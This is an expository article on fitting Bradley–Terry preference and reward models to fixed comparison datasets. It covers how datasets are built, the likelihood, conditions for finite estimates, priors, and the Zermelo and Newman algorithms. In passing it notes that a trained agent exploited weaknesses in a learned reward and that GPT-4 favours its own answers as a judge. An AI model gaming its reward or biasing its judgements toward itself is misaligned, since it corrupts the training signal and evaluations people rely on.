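# Estimating the parameters of preference and reward models from a fixed dataset of comparisons

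## What is estimated and what a fixed dataset contains

A preference model gives the probability that a judge will prefer one item to another. The items can be chess players, wines or, very often today, a language model's answers to a question. Most such models assign each item a score (also called its reward or utility) and turn the difference between two scores into a probability. Analysts can't observe the scores, so they estimate them, or the parameters of a function that computes them, by finding the values that best fit a list of past comparisons. The usual standard of fit is maximum likelihood, under which the best values are those that make the recorded preferences most probable. The estimation is offline if no comparisons are added to the list after fitting starts.

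Ernst Zermelo published the standard model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players from tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces its later spread through psychology, sport and the Elo ratings of chess. Its use for training AI systems grew quickly after *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the table of scores with a neural network. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and picked the clip they preferred, and the network learned from their choices to score clips. Researchers applied the method to text summaries in 2020 and to chat assistants by 2022.

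### One record, and how a dataset comes about

A record in a preference dataset has a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one of them as preferred. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new date. The rejected one suggests saying you were busy and letting the professor deal with it. The usual notation is x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other. A bare record contains no score and doesn't show how much better y⁺ is.

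*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a large dataset was made. The prompts come from two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Seventeen language models wrote the responses, with two different models responding to each prompt. Three to five people then judged each pair on a six-point scale, from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", with no middle option. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, discarded pairs where those three differed by more than two points, and averaged and rounded the judgements for the remaining pairs. The resulting dataset has 40,476 pairs, annotated by more than 6,400 people.

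The average sometimes rounds to zero, which makes a tie. Wang and colleagues publish the tied pairs but, as is common, leave them out when they train reward models. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, about 26% of the annotations are ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores them in both training and testing. Leaving out ties discards evidence that the two scores are close together. Christiano and colleagues kept that evidence by counting a tie as half a vote for each side.

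Other datasets differ at nearly every step:

- For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 2022, crowdworkers made up the prompts as they chatted with the models, as *Decoding Alignment* (2025) infers from Anthropic's description.
- The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, all of human origin, and no hired annotators. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, a comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than its rival and still got the higher vote score.
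- Experts wrote the preferred response in 91% of the 5,386 pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026).
- NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset rates responses one at a time, and researchers build the pairs afterwards from the ratings, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) does.

The judge can also be an AI. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback and Nectar, two datasets from 2023. Such labels are cheap, but Wang and colleagues object that they can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and that GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 samples and found that people and language models agreed around 80% of the time, and 90% at best, while the language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. *TaP* concludes that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. The agreement between people and models supports that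 conclusion, but the agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, since models with similar training can share the same mistakes.

These choices affect what the estimates mean, because the fit estimates the probability of the *recorded label*, whatever process produced it. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer response A to response B. If the dataset keeps one annotator's vote per pair, the label will favour A with probability 0.70. If it keeps the majority of three votes, that probability rises to 0.78, and a model fitted to those labels will put the two scores further apart even though the annotators' opinions are the same. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call the target the conditional preference distribution, which is the probability, given a prompt and a pair of responses, that the label favours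 one response over the other. The fit takes the prompts and pairs as given and does not model how they were chosen.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function σ of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

With scores of 1 and 0, the difference is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −1 gives 0.27. Many statistical papers write the same model with positive "strengths" s = e^r, which makes the probability s_A / (s_A + s_B).

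Zeng and colleagues describe one derivation of the formula, in which the judge perceives each score with a random error and picks the response with the higher perceived score. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula. Normally distributed errors lead instead to the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit very similarly.

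The assumption forces odds to multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2.72 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds, then A must beat C at 7.4 to 1. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) express this restriction by counting free quantities. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items has its own preference probability, and the model has to produce all of these from n − 1 numbers. For ten items, that is 45 probabilities from 9 numbers. Real preferences can violate this restriction, and a later section explains what the estimate means when they do.

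### The log-likelihood, and why it is logistic regression

If the labels are independent of one another once the pairs are given, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the records k = 1, …, n:

ℓ(r) = Σₖ log σ( r(xₖ, yₖ⁺) − r(xₖ, yₖ⁻) )

A record whose preferred response scores 1 point higher contributes log 0.73 = −0.31 to the log-likelihood ℓ. If the preferred response scored 1 point lower, the record would contribute −1.31. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the r that maximises ℓ. In machine-learning papers, the "cross-entropy loss" on preferences is −ℓ, so minimising it gives the same estimate.

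If ten judges compare A with B and seven prefer A, the log-likelihood is 7 log σ(d) + 3 log σ(−d), where d = r_A − r_B. Its maximum is where σ(d) = 0.7, at d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If all ten preferred A, the log-likelihood would keep rising as d grew and would have no maximum, so the next section starts by checking whether a finite estimate exists.

This is ordinary logistic regression. To see it, keep the two responses in the order in which the judge saw them and let z be 1 if the first won and 0 if the second did, which is how *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) stores its records. Each record then contributes

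z log σ(d) + (1 − z) log σ(−d)

where d is the first score minus the second. Logistic regression has the same expression, with d equal to a weighted sum of input variables. Give every item its own input variable, set it to +1 for the item shown first, −1 for the item shown second and 0 for all the rest, and the weighted sum is exactly the difference of the two scores. The regression weights *are* the scores. The regression has no intercept. Adding one would allow for judges who lean towards whichever response comes first. In HelpSteer3-Preference that lean is tiny, with a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

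### Adding a constant changes nothing

Add 5 to both scores in any record and the difference stays the same, so the probability stays the same too:

σ( (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) ) = σ(r_A − r_B)

In a preference dataset for language models, both responses in a record answer the same prompt, so the additive constant in the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x), for any function c of the prompt, leaves every term of the log-likelihood unchanged. The likelihood therefore gives no meaning to a score of zero, or to the claim that an answer to one prompt scores higher than an answer to a different prompt. Comparisons across prompts would constrain the constants relative to one another, but the usual datasets have none.

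Analysts remove the freedom by convention. Fang and colleagues list two common choices: making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response. Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to have mean zero, noting that the rewards' position was "underdetermined". None of these choices affects a predicted preference.

The *scale* of the scores, however, can be estimated from the data, because doubling every score changes the probabilities, for example from 0.73 to 0.88. A one-point difference in score always multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

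### A score for each item, or one function for all of them

The formula leaves open where the scores come from, and the answer changes almost everything about the estimation.

In the older setting, every item has its own free score. This suits tennis players, or a leaderboard where the items are language models and each vote compares two models' replies. In both cases there are few items relative to comparisons, and each item appears in many of them. The scores can predict the result for two items that were never compared, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them, but an item outside the dataset has no score.

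Estimating a separate free score for each response would not work. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each pair has one final label, so maximizing the likelihood would push every winner's score up without limit and every loser's down. A reward model instead computes r(x, y) from the text of the prompt and the response, using one set of parameters for all records. It can therefore score a response that nobody has judged, which is its purpose. This requires the extra assumption that some setting of the parameters gives roughly the right scores.

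The simplest shared function is linear. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, represent each prompt and response by a fixed list of features φ(x, y) and set r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y). The features are typically the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The fit is again a logistic regression, now on the difference φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻). Like a constant shift in the reward, a feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its length, cancels in the difference, so no amount of data can determine its weight. In practice, training most reward models changes the whole network, and the log-likelihood is then no longer a simple function of the parameters.

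### What "without online sampling" rules out

The phrase can exclude two things that have little to do with each other.

Offline estimation fits a model to a fixed dataset without gathering new data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines the offline setting by a static dataset and a ban on further interaction. In the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, the agent kept producing new clips during training, people kept comparing them, and the reward network kept learning from the growing set of comparisons. The term "offline" describes how the model is fitted, so the data may have been collected online. Part of HH-RLHF, for example, comes from an online training process at Anthropic, as *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes, but fitting a model to the downloaded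 file is still offline estimation.

The other kind of online sampling is drawing samples to do a calculation. Some models assign a probability directly to a response, e^r(x, y) / Z(x), where the partition function Z(x) is the sum of e^r over every possible response to the prompt. That sum has too many terms to compute. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes about 10^510 possible responses of a hundred tokens. Usually, the model instead generates responses during training, and these are used to estimate how Z changes with the parameters. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) does this for preference data, and shows that samples from the policy (the language model in training) give an unbiased estimate of the gradient that Z contributes. This requires no annotator and adds nothing to the dataset, but it is still online sampling,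 and generating text at every step takes computation.

A Bradley–Terry fit needs neither. Divide the probability of one response by the sum of the probabilities of the two in the record, and Z(x) cancels:

(e^r_A / Z) / (e^r_A / Z + e^r_B / Z) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The cancellation leaves two terms instead of 10^510. It also makes it possible to use a language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. It fails for some models, and a separate section covers their normalising sum.

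### Why people work with fixed data

An obvious reason to reuse a fixed dataset is that collecting comparisons is expensive. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips. But an annotator for HelpSteer3-Preference reads a context of about 2,600 characters and two responses of about 1,700 each, then writes a justification. Annotators for specialist subjects also need a relevant degree or work experience. Most research groups could not repeat this work for every training run.

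A finished dataset can be reused in many projects. *RightDiff* (2026) combined about 109,000 pairs from four public sources, including HelpSteer3, to train a new kind of reward model. Fixed data also make results easier to reproduce and compare. Two methods that start from the same records and test split differ only in how they use them, without the added differences in data that arise when labels are collected separately on each method's own responses.

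A disadvantage of a fixed dataset is that nobody can collect comparisons for a strange new response that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training improved their system's performance and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

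## Checking that the comparisons determine a finite estimate

When all ten judges prefer A to B, the log-likelihood has no maximum. This is easy to see with two items. In a larger dataset, a group of items can cause the same failure even if every item has both won and lost, and fitting software may still print ordinary-looking numbers. Lester Ford published the exact condition for a finite estimate in 1957.

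### Ford's condition

If every item has its own score and the scores must sum to zero, a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, each group has at least one recorded win over the other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, restate this condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from winner to loser for every record. The graph must be "strongly connected", meaning that a path of arrows leads from every item to every other item. The same condition applies if one item's score, instead of the sum, is set to zero.

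To see why the condition is necessary, suppose group G won every comparison it had with the remaining items. Adding a positive constant c to every score in G leaves score differences within each group unchanged but makes every recorded result between the two groups more probable. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as c grows, and no finite scores maximize it. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, gives the same argument in terms of strengths, where doubling every strength in G must increase the likelihood.

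The condition is also sufficient. If some scores move infinitely far from others, a gap in the ordering of the items widens without limit. By Ford's condition, some item below the gap has beaten some item above it. The log-likelihood term for that comparison falls towards minus infinity, and the other terms cannot offset it because none is ever above zero. The maximum therefore lies at finite scores. It is unique because the log-likelihood is strictly concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction.

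*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a small example. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, as do c and d. Then a beats c in a single game. Every team has a win, but neither c nor d has beaten a or b, so the fit puts a and b infinitely far above c and d. It gives b a probability of 1 of beating d, a team b never played, solely because a beat c once.

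The same paper shows how to find what the data do determine. If paths of arrows lead from i to j and back, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only from i to j, it is 1. If there is no path either way, any probability fits equally well. This is the case for two players who have each played only one game and lost it to the same champion.

### Identifiability is a weaker requirement

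The scores are identifiable if knowing the preference probabilities exactly would determine them up to an additive constant. For any pair that judges compared, the score difference is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of preferring the first item. These differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so a connected comparison graph makes all the scores identifiable, regardless of which items won.

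Whether the estimate is finite also depends on who won. Suppose A and B meet five times and A's true probability of winning is 0.8. The difference in their scores is identifiable and equals log 4 ≈ 1.39. But A wins all five with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so about one dataset in three has no finite estimate.

As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, this means that Ford's condition has to be checked after the results are in. Someone planning a study can only make it likely to hold. Han and colleagues consider designs that include each pair of n items independently, with probability at least p. If the true scores stay within a bounded range and n·p grows faster than (log n)², the probability that a unique finite estimate exists tends to one. A later section covers how accurate that estimate is.

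### Five wins out of five

Take the dataset in which A won all five, so that the log-likelihood is 5 log σ(d), with d again the difference between the two scores. A common way out is to add a prior, a distribution that says which values of d are plausible before anyone looks at the data. With a normal prior of mean zero and variance v, the quantity to maximise becomes

5 log σ(d) − d² / (2v)

Setting its derivative to zero gives d = 5v / (1 + e^d). For v = 1 the solution is d ≈ 1.18, which gives a probability of 0.76 that A is preferred. For v = 4 it is d ≈ 2.13, which gives a probability of 0.89. The votes are the same in both cases and determine the sign of d, but its size depends on the prior.

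For seven wins out of ten, the unpenalised estimate was 0.85. The two priors give 0.58 and 0.76, and still wider priors give estimates that approach 0.85. But for five wins out of five, the estimate grows without limit as the prior widens.

The five wins do rule out values of d below 0.2, since these would give five straight wins a probability under 0.05. "At least 0.2, with no upper limit" is a fair summary of the evidence, and more honest than 1.18 or 2.13 reported without mentioning the prior.

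### Remedies, and what each one assumes

A *ridge penalty* subtracts (λ/2) Σ r_i² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to putting a normal prior with variance 1/λ on each score. The prior used above, with variance 1 on the difference between two scores, corresponds to a variance of ½ on each score. Ridge gives a unique finite estimate for any data, even when the comparison graph is in several disconnected pieces, but it then makes the scores in each piece average zero. If one piece is a professional league and the other a school league, ridge gives the average professional and the average pupil the same score, although nothing in the data supports this.

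Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, prefers a logistic prior. He assumes that an item's probability of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which implies a logistic distribution for its score. The prior has the same effect as adding two fictitious games for each item, one won and one lost, against an imaginary opponent with score zero. These games link every item to every other in both directions through the imaginary opponent, so Ford's condition always holds.

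A weaker correction is the *Jeffreys-prior penalty*, which adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix (a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameters). With only two items, this is equivalent to adding half a fictitious win for each. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis (2023), in *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets*, recommend penalties of this type because they always give finite estimates if the input variables are not redundant. Unlike ridge, the penalty doesn't work when the comparison graph is disconnected.

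*Bounding the parameters* is cruder. If the likelihood keeps rising as the parameters grow, the estimate lands on the bound, so its value depends on which bound was chosen.

| Added to five wins out of five | Estimated difference | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | infinite | 1 |
| Normal prior on the difference, variance 1 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Normal prior on the difference, variance 4 | 2.13 | 0.89 |
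| Logistic prior on each score | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Jeffreys-prior penalty | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| Upper bound of 3 on the difference | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The last remedy is *dropping items* until the rest satisfy the condition. Hunter fitted a version of the model for rankings to the 2002 NASCAR season and left out four of the 87 drivers, who had finished last in every race they entered. Newman removed three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance. The remaining estimates don't depend on a prior, but the dropped items are often the extreme ones, so anyone reporting the ranking should also report where those items belong, such as below everyone else.

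None of these remedies recovers the missing information. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, list most of them and add that some statisticians think they leave inference unsolved. Collecting a few more comparisons between the separated groups may make the estimate finite, but that isn't possible when the dataset is fixed.

### Language-model data fall into thousands of pieces

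The usual preference datasets never compare responses to different prompts, so their comparison graph has at least one separate piece per prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes the typical case as N responses with N/2 comparisons, each response appearing once, but connecting N responses takes at least N − 1 comparisons. With one pair per prompt, the graph of a 40,000-pair dataset has 40,000 separate pieces, each with two responses and a single arrow.

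For contrast, Sun and colleagues cite the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which had 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Ford's condition is easy to meet there.

Collecting more responses per prompt may not make the estimate finite. Suppose a judge ranks four responses to the same prompt and the dataset records all six pairs. The comparisons now connect all four responses, but the top response never loses, so its score goes to infinity. Any consistent ranking fails Ford's condition. The scores can be finite only if judges disagree with each other or a single judge makes inconsistent choices.

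### What a shared scoring function changes

A reward model avoids the problem by computing scores from shared parameters instead of fitting a separate score for each response. Suppose the score depends only on length, with weight θ per hundred words, and the dataset has ten records from ten different prompts. In each record one response is a hundred words longer than the other, and judges preferred the longer one in seven of the ten. The log-likelihood is the same as for seven votes out of ten on a single pair, so the estimate of θ is again about 0.85. This estimate is finite and unique, even though the comparison graph has ten disconnected pieces and separately fitted scores would have no finite estimates.

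With more features, the score is θ·φ(x, y), and each record contributes one vector, the feature difference

δₖ = φ(xₖ, yₖ⁺) − φ(xₖ, yₖ⁻)

A unique finite estimate of θ needs two things of these vectors:

- **Full rank.** No non-zero direction v has v·δₖ = 0 for every record. Otherwise θ can move along v without changing any probability. If every extra hundred words came with exactly one extra bullet point, the data could determine the sum of the two weights but not either weight.
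- **No separation.** No direction v has v·δₖ ≥ 0 for every record and v·δₖ > 0 for at least one. Otherwise moving θ along v makes some labels more probable and none less, forever.

Separation is complete when some v makes every v·δₖ positive. It is quasi-complete when no v does this but some v makes at least one v·δₖ positive and none negative. For example, if the longer response wins in all ten records, separation is complete. If it wins in seven and the responses in the other three are equally long, separation is quasi-complete. The estimate of θ is infinite in both cases.

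Ford's condition is the special case with one feature per item. Let v be 1 for the items in group G and 0 for the rest. Then v·δₖ is 1 when an item in G beats an outsider, −1 when an outsider beats an item in G, and 0 otherwise, so v is a separating direction if no item in G ever loses to an outsider. Similarly, full rank (after fixing the constant) corresponds to a connected graph.

The new conditions are easier to meet with few features and many records. They cannot be met when the feature differences are linearly independent, which is possible whenever there are no more records than features. In that case some v satisfies v·δₖ = 1 for every k, so the data are completely separated whatever the judges chose. A reward model that uses 4,096 features from a language model therefore needs more than 4,096 records to guarantee that this does not happen. Even with more records than features, the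 estimate may be infinite. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis cite a theorem of Candès and Sur that, for certain distributions of the features, the estimate is infinite with probability tending to one when the number of features is a large enough fraction of the number of records.

An assumption about generalisation replaces the missing comparisons. One θ must hold for all prompts, and two responses to the same prompt with identical features must deserve identical scores. In the length example, a hundred extra words must be worth the same in an answer about tax law as in a bedtime story. A connected graph of items needs no such assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can pass every test in this section and still be misleading, as a later section discusses.

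When training changes the whole network, the features change too, and these two conditions are no longer enough to tell whether the comparisons determine a finite estimate. Different parameter values can give identical scores, and a network flexible enough to get every label right can often keep raising the likelihood by enlarging the score differences. The size of its scores then depends on regularisation and on when training stops. Models that compute the reward from a language model's own probabilities can have several best solutions for related reasons.

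### The check, step by step

Testing for infinite estimates directly is more reliable than looking for signs of them in the output of a fit. Rusch and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to a survey about trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the annual fee had also visited, so the true estimate for the fee is infinite. The standard R function stopped after 15 iterations and reported 15.98, with a standard error of 603, a p-value of 0.98 and no warning. An analyst relying on this output could conclude that the fee was irrelevant, when paying it predicted visits perfectly. Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis call such finite values "mere artefacts" of the optimiser stopping early. A large dataset does not rule out the problem, since some estimates are infinite even in their example with more than five million flights and only 37 input variables.

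For a model with one score per item:

1. Ignore the direction of the arrows and find the connected pieces of the comparison graph. If there are several, scores in different pieces have no common scale.
2. Restore the directions and find the strongly connected components, which are the largest groups whose members can all reach one another. A standard graph search does this in time proportional to the number of items plus records. One component means that the estimate is finite and unique.
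3. If there are several components, fit each one separately and report the probabilities between them as 1, 0 or undetermined, following Butler and Whelan, or choose a prior and say which. Butler and Whelan's rule needs no prior.

For a linear score on shared features:

1. Stack the vectors δₖ as the rows of a matrix and compute its rank. If the rank is below the number of features, remove the redundant ones or add a ridge penalty.
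2. Test for separation with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly or nearly so. Maximise Σₖ v·δₖ over v, subject to v·δₖ ≥ 0 for every record and −1 ≤ vⱼ ≤ 1 for every feature. With full rank, a maximum of zero means a unique finite estimate. A positive maximum means separation, and the solution v shows which combination of features is responsible.
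3. If there is separation, look at that combination before penalising it. It may be an accident of a small sample or a real regularity in the labels. Rusch and colleagues advise against simply deleting the features involved, since they are highly predictive.

The R packages *detectseparation* and *divoRce* carry out the separation test. *divoRce*, by Rusch and colleagues, can use exact fractions, which matters in quasi-complete cases because rounding can turn a zero into a small positive number. The main obstacle to testing is the size of the problem. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) notes that linear programs become hard to solve with many input variables. On the flight data, Zietkiewicz and Kosmidis's program had not finished after 12 hours on a laptop.

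Checking training accuracy takes less computation. If any θ ranks the preferred response higher in every training record, that θ is a separating direction, so the unpenalised estimate is infinite. Accuracy below 100% does not show whether the estimate is finite, because separation can be quasi-complete or the optimiser may have stopped too soon. It is best to run the check on the unpenalised problem, because a fit with a ridge penalty always returns finite numbers, whether or not the data determine them.

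## Computing the estimate when every item has its own score

When the comparisons satisfy Ford's condition, the log-likelihood has a single maximum, and a method that keeps increasing the log-likelihood will reach it. Methods differ in speed, sometimes by a factor of a hundred. Zermelo's 1929 paper gave a method simple enough to run by hand, and a slightly rearranged version of that method from 2023 is among the fastest available.

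A three-item example makes the methods easy to compare. A beat B in 3 of 4 comparisons, B beat C in 3 of 4, and A beat C in 9 of 10. The maximum-likelihood strengths (e to the power of the score) are exactly 3, 1 and 1/3, on a scale where their geometric mean is 1. They give odds of 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1, which match all three results. The scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.10.

### Expected wins equal observed wins

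Write w_ij for the number of times item i beat item j, n_ij = w_ij + w_ji for the number of times they met, and p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) for the model's probability that i wins. The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d). Raising r_i slightly therefore raises the log-likelihood at rate 1 − p_ij for each win over j, and lowers it at rate p_ij for each loss to j:

∂ℓ/∂r_i = Σⱼ [ w_ij (1 − p_ij) − w_ji p_ij ] = Σⱼ w_ij − Σⱼ n_ij p_ij

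At the peak this is zero for every item, so each item's observed number of wins equals its expected number under the model, given its schedule of comparisons. A won 12 comparisons, and strengths of 3, 1 and 1/3 give it 4 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.9 = 12 expected wins.

For a given schedule, the estimate therefore depends only on how many times each item won, not on which opponents it beat. Suppose A had beaten B in all four of their comparisons, B had beaten C in all four of theirs, and C had beaten A in two of ten. The win totals would still be 12, 4 and 2, so the estimate would still be 3, 1 and 1/3, although it would no longer match the results for any pair.

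### Zermelo's update and Newman's rearrangement

In terms of strengths, p_ij = s_i / (s_i + s_j), and the condition becomes

Σⱼ w_ij = s_i Σⱼ n_ij / (s_i + s_j)

No general formula solves these equations, because s_i also appears inside the sum on the right. Zermelo's method divides by that sum, computed from the current strengths, and repeats:

s_i ← Σⱼ w_ij / Σⱼ [ n_ij / (s_i + s_j) ]

Newman starts from the same condition but keeps wins and losses on separate sides. Since 1 − p_ij = s_j / (s_i + s_j), it also reads

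Σⱼ w_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j) = s_i Σⱼ w_ji / (s_i + s_j)

and solving for the s_i outside the sum gives a different update:

s_i ← Σⱼ [ w_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j) ] / Σⱼ [ w_ji / (s_i + s_j) ]

With all strengths starting at 1, Zermelo's formula updates A to 12 / (4/2 + 10/2) = 1.71, and Newman's updates it to (3/2 + 9/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 6. Newman's update reaches the best value for A in one step, since A has 12 wins and 2 losses against opponents that both have strength 1. If B and C stayed fixed, each further Zermelo update would remove only a seventh of the remaining distance to 6, because the fraction that remains is A's share of wins, 12/14. An item that wins nearly all its comparisons therefore approaches its estimate very slowly under Zermelo's method.

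A full sweep updates A, then B, then C, each time using the newest values, and then rescales the strengths to geometric mean 1.

| Sweeps | Zermelo: A, B, C | Newman: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1.92, 1.29, 0.40 | 2.68, 1.13, 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.37, 1.25, 0.34 | 3.04, 0.98, 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.60, 1.16, 0.33 | 2.99, 1.00, 0.33 |
| Exact | 3, 1, 0.33 | 3, 1, 0.33 |

Newman's update also makes the simplest failures of Ford's condition easy to see. If an item has never lost, the denominator is zero, so its strength goes to infinity in a single step. Under Zermelo's update, the same strength increases slowly and can appear to have converged.

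### Why no step lowers the likelihood

Neither update can decrease the log-likelihood, because each uses a lower bound on it, a simpler function that equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else.

For Zermelo's update, the terms that involve s_i are (Σⱼ w_ij) log s_i − Σⱼ n_ij log(s_i + s_j). The function −log curves upwards, so its tangent at the current value lies below it. Replacing each −log(s_i + s_j) with its tangent gives the bound, which peaks at Zermelo's new value. Moving to the peak raises the bound, and the log-likelihood must rise too, because it equals the bound at the current value and lies above it elsewhere. Hunter's "MM algorithms" (minorization–maximization) apply this reasoning to a wider family of models.

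Newman uses a different bound. As a function of the new strength t, it is −a/t − bt plus a constant, where a = s_i Σⱼ w_ij s_j / (s_i + s_j) and b = Σⱼ w_ji / (s_i + s_j). The bound has a single peak, and Newman's new value, t = a/(b s_i), is the point on the other side of the peak where the bound has the same height as at t = s_i. The log-likelihood is above the bound there, so the step still increases it. In the example, where the maximum log-likelihood is −7.75, changing A's strength from 1 to 6 raises the log-likelihood from −12.48 to −8.51, while Zermelo's first step raises it only to −10.28.

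The likelihood therefore rises at every step until the strengths stop changing. When Ford's condition holds, they stop changing only at the maximum-likelihood estimate. Newman's argument requires the other strengths to stay fixed while one is updated.

### How much faster, and when the fast version fails

Newman counted the sweeps until every item's probability of beating an average opponent was within a millionth of its final value. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took 1,270 sweeps on average and Newman's took 12, a 104-fold speed-up. On five real datasets, the speed-up ranged from 3.4-fold for plays in American football to 41-fold for 247,531 judgements of which of two photographed people looked older. The photograph data took more than eight minutes with Zermelo's method and 11 seconds with Newman's.

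A weak prior can slow both methods. On records of dominance among 15 wolves, Newman's update took 145 sweeps without a prior and 2,200 with the logistic prior. A likely reason is that only the prior fixes the overall level of the scores, and it adds just two fictitious games per wolf to more than 10,000 real encounters.

Newman's tests did not show why the rearrangement helps, or whether it always does. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, measure speed by the factor that multiplies the remaining error in each sweep once the strengths are close to the estimate. A factor of 0.1 removes 90% of the error per sweep, and a factor above 1 makes the error grow. They prove that Newman's update has a factor below 1 whenever it changes one item at a time. The update can fail if it changes all items at once from the old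 values.

For example, suppose the only data are four comparisons between A and B, of which A won three. Newman's update then reduces to s_A ← 3 s_B and s_B ← s_A / 3. If both scores start at 1, simultaneous updates give 3 and 1/3, then 1 and 1 again, and repeat this cycle forever. Updating A first gives s_A = 3, and then updating B gives s_B = 3/3 = 1, which is the exact answer after one sweep.

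The same flip occurs on any bipartite comparison graph, where the items form two groups and each item is compared only with items in the other group. Exam data have this form if a correct answer counts as the student beating the question. Han and colleagues found that simultaneous updates failed to converge on a simulated bipartite graph. The updates diverged on 20 items arranged in a circle, where each item had beaten only the next one.

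Fang and colleagues warn that simultaneous updates may diverge on *nearly* bipartite graphs. The updates converged on the 500-item graphs of this kind that Han and colleagues simulated, but each sweep multiplied the error by 0.829, compared with 0.128 when items were updated one at a time. Shrinking the error a millionfold takes about 74 sweeps with simultaneous updates and 7 with one-at-a-time updates. Zermelo's method had a factor of 0.836 on the same kind of graph when the strengths were widely spread, so simultaneous updating removed almost all of Newman's advantage.

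Even one-at-a-time updating slows down when only a few comparisons link large groups of items. In the same simulations, its convergence factor rose from 0.149 on evenly connected graphs to about 0.71 on graphs with two clusters. Men's tennis since 1980 is a real example of such weakly linked groups, because players from different eras seldom met. Slow convergence also makes a small change in the estimates a poor reason to stop, since with a factor of 0.99 the remaining error is about 99 times the latest change. Comparing observed with expected wins is a more direct check. In the three-item example, A has 12 observed wins, and after one sweep its expected wins are 10.7 under Zermelo's method and 11.7 under Newman's.

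### Gradient descent and Newton's method

Since the problem is a logistic regression, general-purpose optimisers also work. Each step of gradient descent adds η times the gap, observed wins minus expected wins, to each item's score, where η is a fixed step size. When all scores start equal, the gaps for A, B and C are 5, 0 and −5. With η = 1/6, the first three steps take A's strength to 2.30, 2.63 and 2.79.

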